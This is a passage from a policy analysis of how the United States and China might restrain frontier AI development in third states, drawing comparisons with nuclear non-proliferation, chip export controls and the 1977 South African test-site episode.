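The second row uses an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years, and a project that once needed a power station could fit into an ordinary office building. For this reason the MIRI draft would also restrict research on algorithms. Satellites cannot detect such research, so inspectors would have to rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction.

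The limit of 16 H100s would work better against a single hidden cluster than against many linked ones. At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who linked many such clusters could reach that total much sooner, and inspectors would have to find thousands of small groups of chips worldwide.

### Frontier efforts in third states

No third state seems close to the frontier with a model trained from scratch. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years, made in late 2025, is a rough guide to the gap. Another is the amount of computing used by the French company Mistral, which trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If it ran them for three months at 40 per cent of top speed, it used about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a fiftieth of the run in the example. The table lists the main efforts as of early 2026.

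| Country or region | Effort | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral released Large 3 as an open-weight model in December 2025 | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | The government chose five teams in 2025 to develop national models | Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips; judges eliminated the company Naver after it used part of a Chinese model, Qwen |
| Gulf states | The Emirati group G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain were building very large data centres | American chips, under American licences; an Emirati university built its 2025 model K2 Think on Qwen |
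| India | The government subsidises chips for developers; the company Sarvam trained models of up to 105 billion parameters | Mostly Nvidia chips; Sarvam based an earlier model on one of Mistral's |
| Japan | SoftBank and Preferred Networks trained Japanese-language models | Mostly Nvidia chips; the company ELYZA built 2025 models on Qwen |

Brause and Mulani, in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, assess how far countries control the energy, chips, models and other inputs that AI requires. They call only the United States and China fully sovereign, and South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partly sovereign. They describe the European Union as starting to reduce its dependence.

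Third states can get closer to the frontier by building on existing models. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download free and adapt to any language. A South Korean or Indian developer who fine-tunes such a model needs far fewer chips than Mistral used. Chip counts are therefore a poor guide to which countries could soon possess a dangerous model, though they give a fair idea of which could lead the field.

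### Leverage over the target

In theory, Washington and Beijing have more leverage over these efforts than the superpowers had over most nuclear programmes. Together they control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. Joint action would also prevent either from supplying what the other withheld. If Washington alone refused to sell a country chips, China might eventually sell it Chinese ones, just as rival suppliers undercut nuclear export conditions in the 1970s.

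But several of the most important suppliers are in third states. Brause and Mulani point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two South Korean companies dominate the market for the high-speed memory those chips use. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. The United States would need help from some of these countries to deny chips to the others. If South Korea were the target, it could threaten to withhold memory, though carrying out the threat would do great damage to its own economy.

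Suppliers of AI chips also have less leverage after delivery. A nuclear reactor needs new fuel regularly, so a supplier can threaten to withhold it, whereas an AI chip works for years without further help from its maker. The November rule can impose new legal duties on the chip's owner, but Washington has no general means of switching the chip off.

China's influence through open-weight models is weaker still, because it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, though it could withhold the next version. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) warns that countries relying on open models such as DeepSeek's may still depend on others. A second Chatham House paper (2026) argues that this dependence may not last, because military spending and investment in dual-use AI could help smaller powers catch up. If the United States or China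 used its leverage heavy-handedly, these countries would have another reason to try to catch up.

### Restraining one's own partners

Most of the countries in the table are American allies or partners, so Washington would have to do most of the restraining. The closest precedent is West Germany, which Moscow asked Washington to keep from acquiring nuclear weapons. Washington has shown it can be strict with its partners. It used its influence against South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear weapons programmes, and it now requires licences for chips going to Singapore, which has joined its Pax Silica grouping.

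But its purpose with Singapore is to keep chips from China. Stopping a partner's own AI programme would be very different, especially where American companies sell the chips and help build the data centres, as they do in Abu Dhabi. Some partners would also resist. France at first opposed the European Union's membership of Pax Silica, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, and the Union joined only in late June 2026. France was just as hard to bring into the nuclear rules, and its government now has a national AI company to protect.

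Washington would want something in return, most obviously that Beijing stop its companies from publishing their strongest models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping open-weight models off the agenda because the subject would cause the talks to fail. Free models are also much of what China can offer the developing countries in its new AI organisation. If Beijing agreed, it would give up influence abroad to help enforce a system in which American companies remain ahead.

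Beijing might also prefer several independent AI powers to American dominance. A strong French or Gulf developer would give China's potential customers an alternative to OpenAI, even if it competed with Chinese companies. In the 1960s, Moscow had no comparable reason to welcome a West German bomb.

### Terms that third states would accept

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let states without nuclear weapons renounce them and still use nuclear energy. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because the model that writes a company's software may also find weaknesses in another country's power grid. A government that renounced frontier AI would therefore give up economic benefits as well as military ones, and it would want substantial compensation.

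The United States and China could most plausibly offer third states access to AI in return for accepting limits. Chatham House recommends that middle powers offer frontier companies their specialised strengths in exchange for guaranteed long-term use of advanced models or computing. The MIRI proposal offers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would also hold the United States and China to the same training ceiling as everyone else from the start, a clear advantage over the NPT, whose disarmament article contains no number or deadline. If the two countries instead banned frontier training elsewhere while continuing it themselves, the arrangement would be more unequal than the NPT, and other states would be much harder to persuade.

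Third states would still have reason to distrust a promise of access. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* argues that American export-control directives have revealed an effective "kill switch" over American models, and that other countries will therefore not give up Chinese ones. A country that Washington cuts off can now turn to Beijing. A joint arrangement would remove that protection, so closer cooperation between the two powers would make them less trustworthy as suppliers.

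Other countries would also object to a council whose only initial members were the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly and that others could join later. Similar assurances about nuclear inspection did not satisfy the Euratom countries in 1967, and the NPT's negotiators had to rewrite the safeguards article for them.

### A replay of August 1977

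Suppose a country that does business with both powers but is allied with neither starts the 145-day training run in the example. The next table follows the main steps of the response to South Africa's test site.

| Step in August 1977 | AI equivalent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev tells Carter about the site | One power tells the other about the data centre | Could hold if the country is not a valued partner |
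| American satellites confirm the report within days | Satellites confirm the buildings and power supply | Holds for the site, breaks for its purpose |
| Washington involves France, the reactor supplier | Washington and Beijing approach chip suppliers and cloud companies | Holds best before delivery |
| Western governments make a common set of demands | The two powers demand that the run stop or stay below a limit | Breaks, because they have agreed no limit |
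| South Africa gives three assurances | The country promises not to train a dangerous model | Easy to obtain, very hard to check |
| The United States keeps watching the site | Inspectors or chip records show what happens next | Breaks without access to the chips |

The new incident channel might not cover the first message, since a training run going to plan is not an incident. A warning based on an informant or intercepted messages would also reveal more about its source than Brezhnev did by reporting what a satellite had photographed.

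The Cold War comparison fails most seriously when the other government tries to confirm the warning. A shaft in the Kalahari with a tower above it had hardly any innocent use. Thousands of data centres do ordinary work, and a host government could say that its own was for hospitals or banks. Even if both powers learned what the model was for, they might disagree about whether it was dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has a similar problem. The two governments would therefore have nobody to produce a finding that both accepted.

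The timetable is more encouraging. South Africa gave its assurances about two weeks after Brezhnev's message. If analysts took a month to recognise a training run and diplomats took another two weeks, about a hundred days of the run would remain. Construction of the data centre would have given warning much earlier. But after three more years of algorithmic progress, the same 100,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about five days.

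A promise about training is also worth less than South Africa's promise not to test. Seismometers around the world can detect an underground nuclear explosion, so South Africa could not have tested a weapon secretly. A completed training run leaves a file that someone can copy and hide. The three assurances of 1977 left South Africa free to continue enriching uranium, and a similar promise about one data centre would leave a country free to fine-tune open-weight models elsewhere.

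The sequence would probably end at the first step if the suspected state were a real ally. Washington would be unlikely to tell Beijing about a suspicious South Korean project before raising it with Seoul, and might never tell Beijing. It could then press Seoul alone, as it did over South Korea's plutonium in 1975.

### Narrower aims

Incident warnings are the easiest form of cooperation because each power asks only to hear about accidents that could hurt it. To extend the warnings to third states, the two powers would need to do little more than decide to pass them on. According to VOA, Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what US-China relations allow.

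Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups would require more from companies and less from allies. In May 2026 Bessent announced plans for a "protocol" with this aim, TAG24 reports. Developers would need to protect models from theft, check customers, and test for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. A useful protocol would also have to address open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrow ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills, which would still allow most open-weight releases. Beijing would find this easier to accept than a general limit, but the two governments would still have to agree on a test for those skills.

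Common security rules for exports would affect third states most directly. The United States and China could each agree to sell large numbers of chips only to data centres that protect the chips from theft, identify their main customers and report resales. Buyers could still train frontier models, so they would have less reason to object than if the two powers tried to stop them from doing so. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines also set conditions on sales, and the chip rules would share their weakness, since a country could avoid the conditions by making its own chips.

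The main obstacle is that American chip controls target China, so Beijing would be joining a system led by a country that is trying to deny it the best chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The two governments could start with rules on theft and resale and leave the dispute over Chinese purchases to other talks. Similarly, American and Soviet experts worked on export lists while Western governments restricted their own sales to the Soviet Union.
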